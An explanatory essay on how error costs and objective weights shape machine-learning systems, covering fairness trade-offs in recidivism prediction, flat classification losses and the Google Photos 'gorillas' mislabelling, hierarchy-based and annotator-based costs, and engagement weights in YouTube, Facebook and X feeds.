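FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. The tool correctly flags a share b × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing by 1 − b converts this to the share of non-reoffenders who are falsely flagged.

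Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. In both, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, although the tool has the same predictive value and miss rate in both.

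Equalising the false positive rates makes something else unequal. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would mean flagging 280 people who do not reoffend. To keep the predictive value at 60%, the tool would also have to flag 420 people who do, but the group contains only 300. If it still caught 180 of them, 39% of the people flagged in the second group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first. Lowering the first group's rate to 17% while keeping its predictive value at 60% would mean missing 74% of its reoffenders. The conflict would disappear only if the two groups had equal base rates or the predictions were perfect.

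In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues gave preventing one violent crime a value of 1 and detaining one person a cost of c. The policy with the highest total value detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. Equalising false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group, and therefore a different cost ratio. For example, a court with thresholds of 50% for one group and 60% for another would count a missed reoffender as equally bad as a false alarm in the first group, but two-thirds as bad in the second.

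"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" uses the Broward data to estimate the effect of equalising false positive rates while detaining 30% of defendants. Violent crime by released defendants would rise by about 7% compared with a single threshold, and 14% of detainees would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

This is a strong argument for a single threshold if the estimated risks are right and detention is equally harmful for everyone. Neither condition can be assumed. The Broward data record new arrests, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group would inflate its measured risk. Detention may also do more harm to someone who would lose a job or has children at home.

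### Who should set the ratio

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions that come before the conclusion, such as how to classify the evidence. Her main example was a study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, and calling it benign makes harm to the public more likely.

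The Philadelphia researchers faced a similar choice between counting criminal charges and counting convictions. They counted charges because, Berk and colleagues argued, many murder cases collapse when witnesses are afraid to testify. This choice affects the reported errors before anyone discusses a cost ratio. If charges are counted, a forecast that someone will commit murder is scored as correct even when prosecutors charge an innocent person, whereas counting convictions makes it a false positive when the case against a killer collapses.

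In *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020), Justin Biddle applied this reasoning to tools such as COMPAS. He argued that developers make value-laden trade-offs throughout the process, including when they decide what to predict, which data to use, where to set the thresholds and which definition of fairness to adopt. The score a court receives reflects those decisions, even when it is presented as neutral.

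Karaca makes the narrower claim that the training data cannot determine error costs, so modellers have to make social value judgements when they set them, guided by how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate. Deciding whether a finished model fits its test data well enough also requires such judgements, he argues, though measuring the fit does not. He also points out that people can investigate why a modeller chose certain error costs even when a neural network is too complex to follow.

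Jeffrey's objection to Rudner applies here too, because a team that trains a model without error costs can report each person's risk and let others set the threshold. Karaca's argument is therefore strongest for models with the costs built into training. A team that leaves them out would still have to choose between charges and convictions.

Berk and colleagues report that Philadelphia's judges asked for the murder forecasts to help them decide on bail. Officials had chosen the cost ratio of ten for a programme in which a false positive meant extra help and closer supervision. At a bail hearing, a false positive could mean months in jail for someone who has not been convicted. Judges who received only the word "murder" could not apply a different ratio. If they also received the estimated risk, such as 6%, they could decide that it did not justify detention.

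Karaca's "intended users" are also not the people who bear most of the harm from a model's errors. In Philadelphia, the department's leaders chose the ratio. False positives put probationers under closer supervision, and false negatives harmed victims of violent crime. These groups overlap, since 16% of the city's murder victims in 2006 were on probation or parole. Neither account of the Philadelphia models mentions asking probationers or victims' families what ratio they would choose. Berk and colleagues did say that citizens or their leaders could decide one trade-off, which was whether the gain in legitimacy from removing race from the model was worth raising its forecasting error by 2%.

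Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity. In Britain, the campaign group Statewatch revealed in April 2025 that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could identify people likely to kill, under a scheme first called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry said the work was only research. Homicide is much rarer in England and Wales than in Philadelphia, so a tool of similar quality that caught the same share of killers would probably wrongly flag far more than 15 people for each killer it identified.

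## Image classifiers that treat every confusion as equally bad

Philadelphia's officials could give their cost ratio as a single number because the murder forecast had only two outcomes. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes can mistake each class for 999 others, so its cost matrix has 999,000 entries for errors. Filling them in at ten seconds each would take more than a year of full-time work. Hardly anyone does so, partly because of the work involved and partly because the usual methods of training neural networks have never required such a matrix.

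### How equal counting became the default

The perceptron, an early neural network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957 and 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. In its standard form, its weights change only when it makes a mistake. The learning rule adds the inputs to the weights after a wrong no and subtracts them after a wrong yes. Both corrections are the same size, so the rule treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

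In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the error of a network with several layers. They measured error by squaring the differences between the network's outputs and the correct ones. From about 1988 to 1990, researchers began to replace squared error with cross-entropy, which they combined with softmax, a formula that converts a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

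One attraction of cross-entropy was faster training, which has nothing to do with how much harm a mistake causes. Suppose a network with a single yes-or-no output gives yes a probability of 0.01 when the truth is yes. Cross-entropy then pushes the score up about 50 times as hard as squared error does, so training corrects confident mistakes much sooner.

With many classes, cross-entropy is a flat loss, meaning that it penalises every wrong class alike, however harmful the confusion. It depends only on the probability given to the true class. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51, whether the photograph shows a beagle and the other 0.4 goes to "basset hound" or it shows a Black man and the other 0.4 goes to "gorilla". Training then lowers the score of the wrong class by the same amount in both cases. Squared error, summed over all classes, depends on how the 0.4 is divided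 among the wrong classes, but not on which classes they are. It is 0.32 if one class gets all of it and 0.20 if four share it equally.

A flat training loss can still be a sensible choice. In 1991 Michael Richard and Richard Lippmann showed that networks trained with squared error or cross-entropy estimate the probability of each class if the network is flexible enough and the training data are plentiful and representative. They noted that users could then apply other measures of risk to the outputs. Elkan recommended this procedure ten years later, but it works only if someone applies the costs.

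### What ImageNet rewarded

Researchers who competed on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated the field in the 2010s, had little reason to take that second step. The usual scores were top-1 error, the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which none of its first five guesses is right. Under top-5 scoring, a program that includes "beagle" among its five guesses for a photograph of a beagle is counted as correct, whatever the other four guesses are.

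ImageNet's data would have allowed a score that counted some mistakes as worse than others. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with dogs under animals, for example. Researchers soon used this hierarchy to measure the severity of a mistake by how far up they had to go to find a category that contained both the true label and the predicted one.

The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition tried a measure that counted some confusions as worse than others, but dropped it from 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error. That year, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues reported their deep-learning results using only top-1 and top-5 error. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) that this set the precedent for later work.

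The rankings agreed, and the hierarchical measure looked redundant, because networks had made little progress on the severity of their mistakes. The measure counts a correct answer as zero, so its average over all images equals the error rate times the average severity of a mistake. In one of Bertinetto and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network was wrong on 31.6% of images with an average severity of 6.97, which gives 2.20 per image. If severity hardly differs between networks, the average follows the error rate. Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known networks from several years and found that the number of mistakes had fallen sharply but the severity of those that remained had barely changed.

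### "Gorillas" in Google Photos

In late June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, complained on Twitter that the new Google Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas". According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied about two hours later and asked to examine the data. Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped using the label, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Zunger promised longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

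Google Photos was still blocking the label in 2018, when WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* described a test with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. The app could still find baboons and orangutans, but in 2023 The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* reported that it no longer could. Apple's app had a similar gap. In 2026 ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reported complaints that the app's newer search tool struggled to find a monkey at the zoo, but this could be an ordinary failure.

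Google's spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", which is a claim about a cost ratio. Suppose one in every 100,000 photographs that the app would label "gorilla" shows a person. Blocking the label is right only if that one mistake is worse than losing 99,999 correct labels. Margaret Mitchell, who later worked with the Photos team, supported the block, at least for a while, because people seldom need to label a gorilla and the mistake perpetuates harmful stereotypes.

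In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that Google had probably trained the system with a uniform loss, which gives every error the same cost. Google and its users would clearly have chosen a different loss. Russell also pointed out that a system with thousands of labels has millions of possible costs, too many to write down in advance, and suggested that a machine should instead treat the loss as uncertain.

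Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave the Times a different explanation. They said the training data contained too few photographs of Black people and Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. In the press reports on the case, neither Google nor the former employees said which loss function the system used, and Russell inferred it from common practice. He may well have been right, but that would not prove that the loss function caused the mistake.

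Both explanations can be true. A shortage of photographs can explain why the network gave "gorilla" too high a probability, and equal costs can explain why the app displayed the label. Suppose the network gave a photograph of a Black man a 0.7 probability of showing a gorilla and a 0.3 probability of showing a person. With equal costs, "gorilla" has the lower expected cost. If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as calling a gorilla a person, the expected cost is 300 for "gorilla" and 0.7 for "person", so the app should choose "person". Those unequal costs would have prevented the insult even with the same poor data, unless the network's confidence in "gorilla" was above 99.9%.

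Using the same error cost in training might have achieved much less. If the network already classified its few training photographs of Black people correctly, a larger penalty for misclassifying them would have changed little, for the reason Byrd and Lipton found. More photographs would have helped the network recognise new faces.

But better data only make the mistake rarer. Google Photos had 500 million users by 2018. If each had one photograph of a person, an error rate of one in a million would produce 500 such labels. Testing could have caught the problem before release, but testers look hardest for mistakes they have been told are serious. According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Zunger said that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs, so a shortage of photographs of Black people was probably not the only reason it confused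 people with animals. A flat loss penalises both mistakes equally, although only the gorilla label repeats an old racist insult.

### Costs from a family tree

A designer can use a hierarchy to fill in all 999,000 costs without judging each one. In 2010 Jia Deng, first author of the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, and colleagues used distances in the WordNet tree as costs. Interest then faded until Bertinetto and colleagues at the self-driving car company Five AI proposed two replacements for ordinary cross-entropy.

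Consider a tree with four labels. "Beagle" and "basset hound" are under "dog", and "bus" and "lorry" are under "vehicle". Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the prediction into steps, first the probability that the image shows a dog and then the probability that the dog is a beagle. The loss is

−Σ e^(−α × d) × ln(p_d)

where p_d is the probability of the correct branch at depth d, given the branch above it. The setting α determines how quickly the weights shrink further down the tree. With α = 0.5, a network that gives a beagle photograph 0.6 for the right answer has a loss of 0.19 if the other 0.4 goes to "basset hound" and 0.31 if it goes to "bus". Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases.

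The other method, soft labels, changes the target. In ordinary training, the target for a beagle photograph is 100% beagle. Soft labels give each class a share proportional to e^(−β × distance), where the distance is the height of the nearest category that the class shares with the correct one, divided by the height of the tree. With β = 5, the target for a beagle is 91.3% beagle, 7.5% basset hound and 0.6% for each vehicle.

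Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on 608 classes from ImageNet, arranged in a tree of height 13, and on 1,010 classes of living things from the iNaturalist collection, arranged in a biological tree with eight levels. These are some of their results. The last column includes correct answers, which count as zero:

| Images | Training loss | Wrong first guesses | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
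|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet | Hierarchical, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet | Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist | Cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist | Hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist | Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

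On ImageNet, the stronger hierarchical loss made the average mistake 6% less severe than with ordinary cross-entropy, but increased the number of mistakes by 18%. If harm is proportional to severity, total harm rose. On iNaturalist, a mild setting reduced severity slightly without adding mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues presented the methods as a way to trade accuracy for less severe mistakes, and found this trade-off in all the methods they compared.

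Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, questioned whether the trade had any benefit. They counted mistakes at each level of severity and found that the retrained networks made about as many severe mistakes as before and many more mild ones. Average severity can hide this because extra mild mistakes lower it. If a network makes 300 mistakes with a severity of 10, its average is 10. If another makes the same 300 mistakes and 100 more with a severity of 2, its average is 8, even though it is the worse network.

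### Costs at test time

Karthik and colleagues trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and applied the costs afterwards, by choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. They did not claim the rule was new, and it had appeared in a 1973 textbook. They noted that Deng and colleagues had done something very similar in 2010, but with classifiers too weak to make it useful.

Suppose that, in the four-label tree, confusing two dogs or two vehicles costs 1 and confusing a dog with a vehicle costs 2. A network gives an image probabilities of 0.40 for beagle, 0.35 for bus and 0.25 for lorry. The expected cost is 1.20 for "beagle" (0.60 × 2) and 1.05 for "bus" (0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 2). The program should answer "bus", which has the lower expected cost because the image probably shows a vehicle.

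This rarely changes the first guess of a modern network. Karthik and colleagues proved that when the costs come from a tree of categories, a class with a probability above 0.5 always has the lowest expected cost. Switching to another class whose nearest shared category is at height h adds h times the probability of the original class to the expected cost, and saves at most h times the combined probability of all the other classes. Networks are often more than 50% confident, so the method made wrong first guesses only marginally less severe. It improved the rest of the list much more, moving related classes up into the first 5 or 20 guesses with almost no loss of accuracy. That helps when a person picks from a list of suggestions, but not when an app displays only one label.

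It also left the probabilities intact. On the ImageNet classes, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.6 percentage points with ordinary cross-entropy and 59 with soft labels at β = 5. A standard correction reduced the soft-label gap to 11 points. Soft labels can be expected to distort confidence, since they train the network to report less than 100% even for an unmistakable beagle. These results favour applying costs in the decision rather than in training.

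Neither approach solves the problem that Google had, because distance in a hierarchy measures similarity, not harm. People and gorillas belong to the same biological family, while dogs and cats share only an order, the next level up, so a biological hierarchy would treat calling a person a gorilla as a milder mistake than calling a dog a cat. Bertinetto and colleagues wrote that a self-driving car makes a worse error when it mistakes a person for a tree than when it mistakes a lamppost for a tree, but WordNet groups people and trees together as living things and so would rank the two errors the other way. Distance in a hierarchy also gives the same penalty to calling a gorilla a person as to calling a person a gorilla, although only the second is insulting.

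The test-time rule works with any cost matrix, including a lopsided one based on harm, where the 0.5 limit no longer applies, as the Google example with a cost of 1,000 shows. A team could also set costs for groups of labels instead of judging every pair. If it sorted 1,000 labels into ten groups, such as people, animals and vehicles, it would need 90 costs between groups and perhaps one for confusions within each group.

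There is some evidence that such costs work better at test time than in training. Both teams repeated their experiments with the labels shuffled around the tree, so the costs no longer matched how similar the images looked. Bertinetto and colleagues found that their networks became far worse at keeping mistakes close to the correct label in the tree, and warned that the data may limit how well training can enforce a chosen set of relationships between labels. Karthik and colleagues' test-time rule still produced much better-ordered guesses than the methods that used the shuffled tree in training, and its accuracy barely changed.

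### Costs from human disagreement

The methods so far give every beagle mistaken for a basset hound the same cost, even if one photograph is sharp and another is a blur. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, set a separate cost for each example, in tasks with two classes. Where several people labelled the same example, the cost is the size of

ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

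If ten annotators all say yes, the penalty for a mistake is 2.40. If they split six to four, it is 0.34, about a seventh as much, because either answer is defensible. A model's score is the total penalty for its mistakes divided by the total penalty for getting everything wrong.

One of the datasets contains 8,040 barn-camera images of turkeys, which annotators had checked for visible injuries. A network was wrong on 6.7% of test images but had a cost-weighted error of only 4.2%, so its mistakes were mostly on images that people disagreed about. On online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity, the figures were 5.3% and 1.8%. For photographs of wild and cultivated plants, they were much closer, at 11.7% and 10.4%. The plant costs came from the confidence ratings of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are a doubtful substitute for votes. Kang and Mussmann checked such ratings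 on the comments and found that the ratings hardly matched how much people agreed.

Using the costs in training did not reliably help. Weighting the turkey images by cost reduced the cost-weighted error from 4.2% to 3.6%, but doing the same with the plants raised it from 10.4% to 11.1%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases. The new score also ranked models in nearly the same order as the plain error rate. The ImageNet organisers gave the same reason for dropping their hierarchical measure. The new score may be more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes a model makes than for choosing between models.

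Agreement among annotators measures how clear an image is, not how much harm a mistake would do. Annotators would all agree that a clear photograph of Alciné shows a person, so a mistake on it would carry a high penalty. But missing an obvious injury on a turkey would carry the same penalty if annotators agreed just as strongly.

Disagreement can also reflect who the annotators are. If a comment demeans a small group and only the few annotators from that group recognise the insult, the vote will split and a mistake on that comment will count for little. Kang and Mussmann recommend using a diverse set of annotators and reporting who they were. They also advise checking whether low agreement is concentrated on examples involving a particular group before giving mistakes on those examples less weight.

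## Engagement weights in social media feeds, 2012 to 2026

Until 2012, YouTube mostly recommended the videos people were most likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a viewer who clicked and left after ten seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. That year the company began to favour videos that people would watch for longer.

In 2016 YouTube's engineers described a ranking model that put watch time into the training loss, using weights similar to the class weights in the screening example. Each video that someone clicked on was weighted by the time they spent watching it, and each video they passed over had a weight of 1. Suppose 100 people see the thumbnails of two videos. Ten click on the first and leave after half a minute, while four click on the second and watch for eight minutes. Without weights, the model would learn click odds of 10/90,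 or 0.11, for the first video and 4/96, or 0.04, for the second. With weights, the odds become 5/90, or 0.06, and 32/96, or 0.33, so the second video ranks higher. The weighted odds are close to the average number of minutes watched per person who saw the thumbnail, which is 0.05 for the first video and 0.32 for the second.

Watch time counts every minute equally, including minutes the viewer later regrets. Most large platforms now combine several signals. A model predicts how likely each user is to like, reply to, share or report a post. The platform multiplies each probability by a number, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Each number is an objective weight, the multiplier on one goal when a designer combines several into a single score.

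The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people set the weights. A feed needs at most a few dozen weights, far fewer than the error costs of an image classifier, so a company can consider each one. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) say that employees usually choose them using surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to different users. They also quote a formula from leaked TikTok documents, which has separate weights for the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the chance of a play and the expected playing time.

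### Facebook's points

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing fewer posts than before. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), used internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen to describe what the company did next. It built a measure called "meaningful social interactions", launched it in early 2018 and favoured posts that would score well on it. These were the points:

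| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. With no discount, 60 likes were worth 60 points. Ten angry reactions (50 points) and five short comments (150 points) from strangers were also worth 60, because their total of 200 was multiplied by 0.3.

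In an internal note from December 2017, Facebook staff asked how the company could use rigorous research to set the weights "in a little over one month". Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who had responded than about the type of response. The company also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback.

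The weights therefore came partly from what people said they valued and partly from what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The formula gave a five-word insult the same 30 points as a five-word congratulation, much as a flat loss penalises every misclassification equally.

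At least one Facebook employee asked whether making reactions worth five likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. Nieman Lab (2021), a site about journalism, reproduced the employee's message in its summary of a Washington Post investigation of the same documents. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

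Publishers and politicians had meanwhile adapted. Metz describes a Facebook memo from November 2018, which found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Its author warned that some publishers would exploit this. In April 2019, another internal note reported complaints from several European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

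Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down by halving their scores. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

By 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and that September it announced a cut to zero. In a July proposal, staff described consulting the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the weight fell to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before.

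A Facebook spokeswoman defended the original change, telling Metz that it was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that a lot of research had gone into it and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch. An internal review from 2019 also found benefits during 2018, including more social interactions, daily users and revenue. But daily use on Android phones in India fell, and Facebook adopted a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries.

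The technology site Techdirt criticised the Post's account for singling out anger, since Facebook had given five points to every reaction, including "love". The criticism is fair if readers concluded that Facebook had set out to promote anger. But Facebook still chose equal weights, and these had unequal effects because people use the reactions on different kinds of posts.

The evidence about harm varies in quality. The political parties were describing their own behaviour and had a reason to blame Facebook for it. The link between angry reactions and misinformation is a correlation, and angry posts might have spread widely under any formula. The results of cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero are better evidence, because Facebook changed the weight and then measured what people saw. But they concern only one weight and are weak evidence about the 30 points for comments.

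### The weights that X published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the most important part was the formula for combining predictions, which no major platform had published before. Twitter changed the formula's weights often, so it stored them separately from the code and had to publish them in another file.

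Twitter became X that July and, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, did not keep the published code up to date. X released new code in January 2026. The newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists 19 actions that the new model predicted, but the numerical weights were missing until X added them in August. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* (2026) reports that Keith Coleman, the company's vice president of product, said X wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

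The table compares the 2023 and 2026 weights. The 2023 values come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, which analyses the code, and from PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software. The 2026 values come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | not listed |
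| Copied link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Reports differ on some of the weights. In 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, valued a reply at 27 retweets, while the later weight of 13.5 makes it worth 27 likes. Twitter updated the file soon after the release, which may explain the difference. For August 2026, Business Today gives a new follow a weight of 8, but Foreground Digital's table and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, both give 4. Hutchinson adds that a weight of 4 is eight times that of a like, so Business Today probably mistook this multiple for the weight.

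### Why the weights are not exchange rates

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, because the weight of 234 for a report is 468 times the weight of 0.5 for a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.023. The two almost cancel out, even though the viewer is 500 times as likely to like the post as to report it.

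Here is how the two sets of weights would rank a holiday photograph and a political insult for one hypothetical viewer, counting only these four actions:

| | Holiday photograph | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a copied link | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a report | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.089 | **0.112** |
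| Score with the August 2026 weights | **0.058** | 0.035 |

The insult ranks first in 2023 because replies counted for so much, and the photograph ranks first in 2026. A report had a larger negative weight in 2023, but the insult still ranks above the photograph that year. The ranking depends on the size of each weight relative to the others, as with the entries in a cost matrix.

Small weights can matter too. In August 2026 each second of predicted viewing time had a weight of 0.004. If the model predicts plain seconds, ten seconds of viewing add 0.04 to a post's score, more than a 5% chance of a like adds. In October X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and another to identify posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X had not disclosed how much influence the models would have,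 and that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation, which is also the weakness of YouTube's watch time.

According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much the company values an action and how often it happens. Rare actions get larger weights so that their tiny probabilities can affect the ranking. This adjustment resembles class balancing, and a weight based only on harm would not need it. An outsider cannot tell how much of the −234 weight on reports reflects a judgment about harm and how much compensates for the rarity of reports.

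The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, lists five values for "not interested": −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in a later release. The weight of a like has also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" has fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. A report has fallen from 468 to 331 times the weight of a like, although its own weight is still −234. Mick's summary that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty is true relative to a copied link, whose weight is still 20, but not relative to a like.

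X makes further judgements about what people should see by adjusting a post's total score and, in one case, a weight itself. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. For original posts, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other.

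Nobody can tell from these numbers alone how many people will see a post. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned against assuming that the posts would reach two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post, and those people's reactions change later predictions, so the post's reach could grow by less or more than the multiplier.

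### What people see and what they say they want

Platforms that use these weights treat behaviour as evidence of what people want. In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its formula, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption on 806 American users. They reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

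These are the differences between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after a political tweet | −0.17 |
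| Reader's view of their own side after a political tweet | +0.08 |

The researchers had registered these outcomes in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets than when they see the most recent ones, so time spent on a site is a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they see there.

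Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets each participant said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but a side effect may have been more political tweets that the reader already agreed with.

The study compares a whole algorithm with a simple list, and the algorithm also draws on accounts that people do not follow, so the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from the weights. Giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like probably favoured posts that start arguments, but testing this would mean changing only that weight.

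Outside researchers cannot change X's weights, but they can reorder the feed after it reaches a user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for ten days with 1,256 consenting users of X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers showed some participants more of these and others fewer. In the version published in Science in 2025, the change in exposure shifted people's feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

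Two points is a small shift, but it came from reordering one feed for ten days. The experiment is also better evidence of cause than the Twitter audit, because the researchers changed only how much hostile content people saw. In effect, they added a new weight to the formula. No button on X means "this post treats opponents as enemies", so a formula based only on users' actions can't measure that harm directly, but a language model can estimate it from the text.

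A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed its browser extension, which could add posts as well as reorder them. The researchers assigned one-seventh of them to each ranking and two-sevenths to a control group that kept the ordinary feed. According to its full title, the study reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement". If that is right, it fits Facebook's experience with the angry reaction, where removing a harmful incentive did not reduce activity.

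Only 9,386 participants, or 55%, kept the extension for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. If people who disliked an alternative ranking were more likely to remove the extension, the remaining participants would make that ranking look better than it was. The researchers also recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so the results may not apply to people who use social media only on their phones.

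### Choosing weights with noise and gaming in mind

Milli, Pierson and Garg tried to work out what the weights should be. In their model, a platform ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. Each kind of behaviour has two properties that matter for the ranking. Value-faithfulness is how much more the user engages with the better item than with the worse one. Variance is how much random error there is in the predictions. If the people who make the items do not try to game the system, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to

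value-faithfulness / variance

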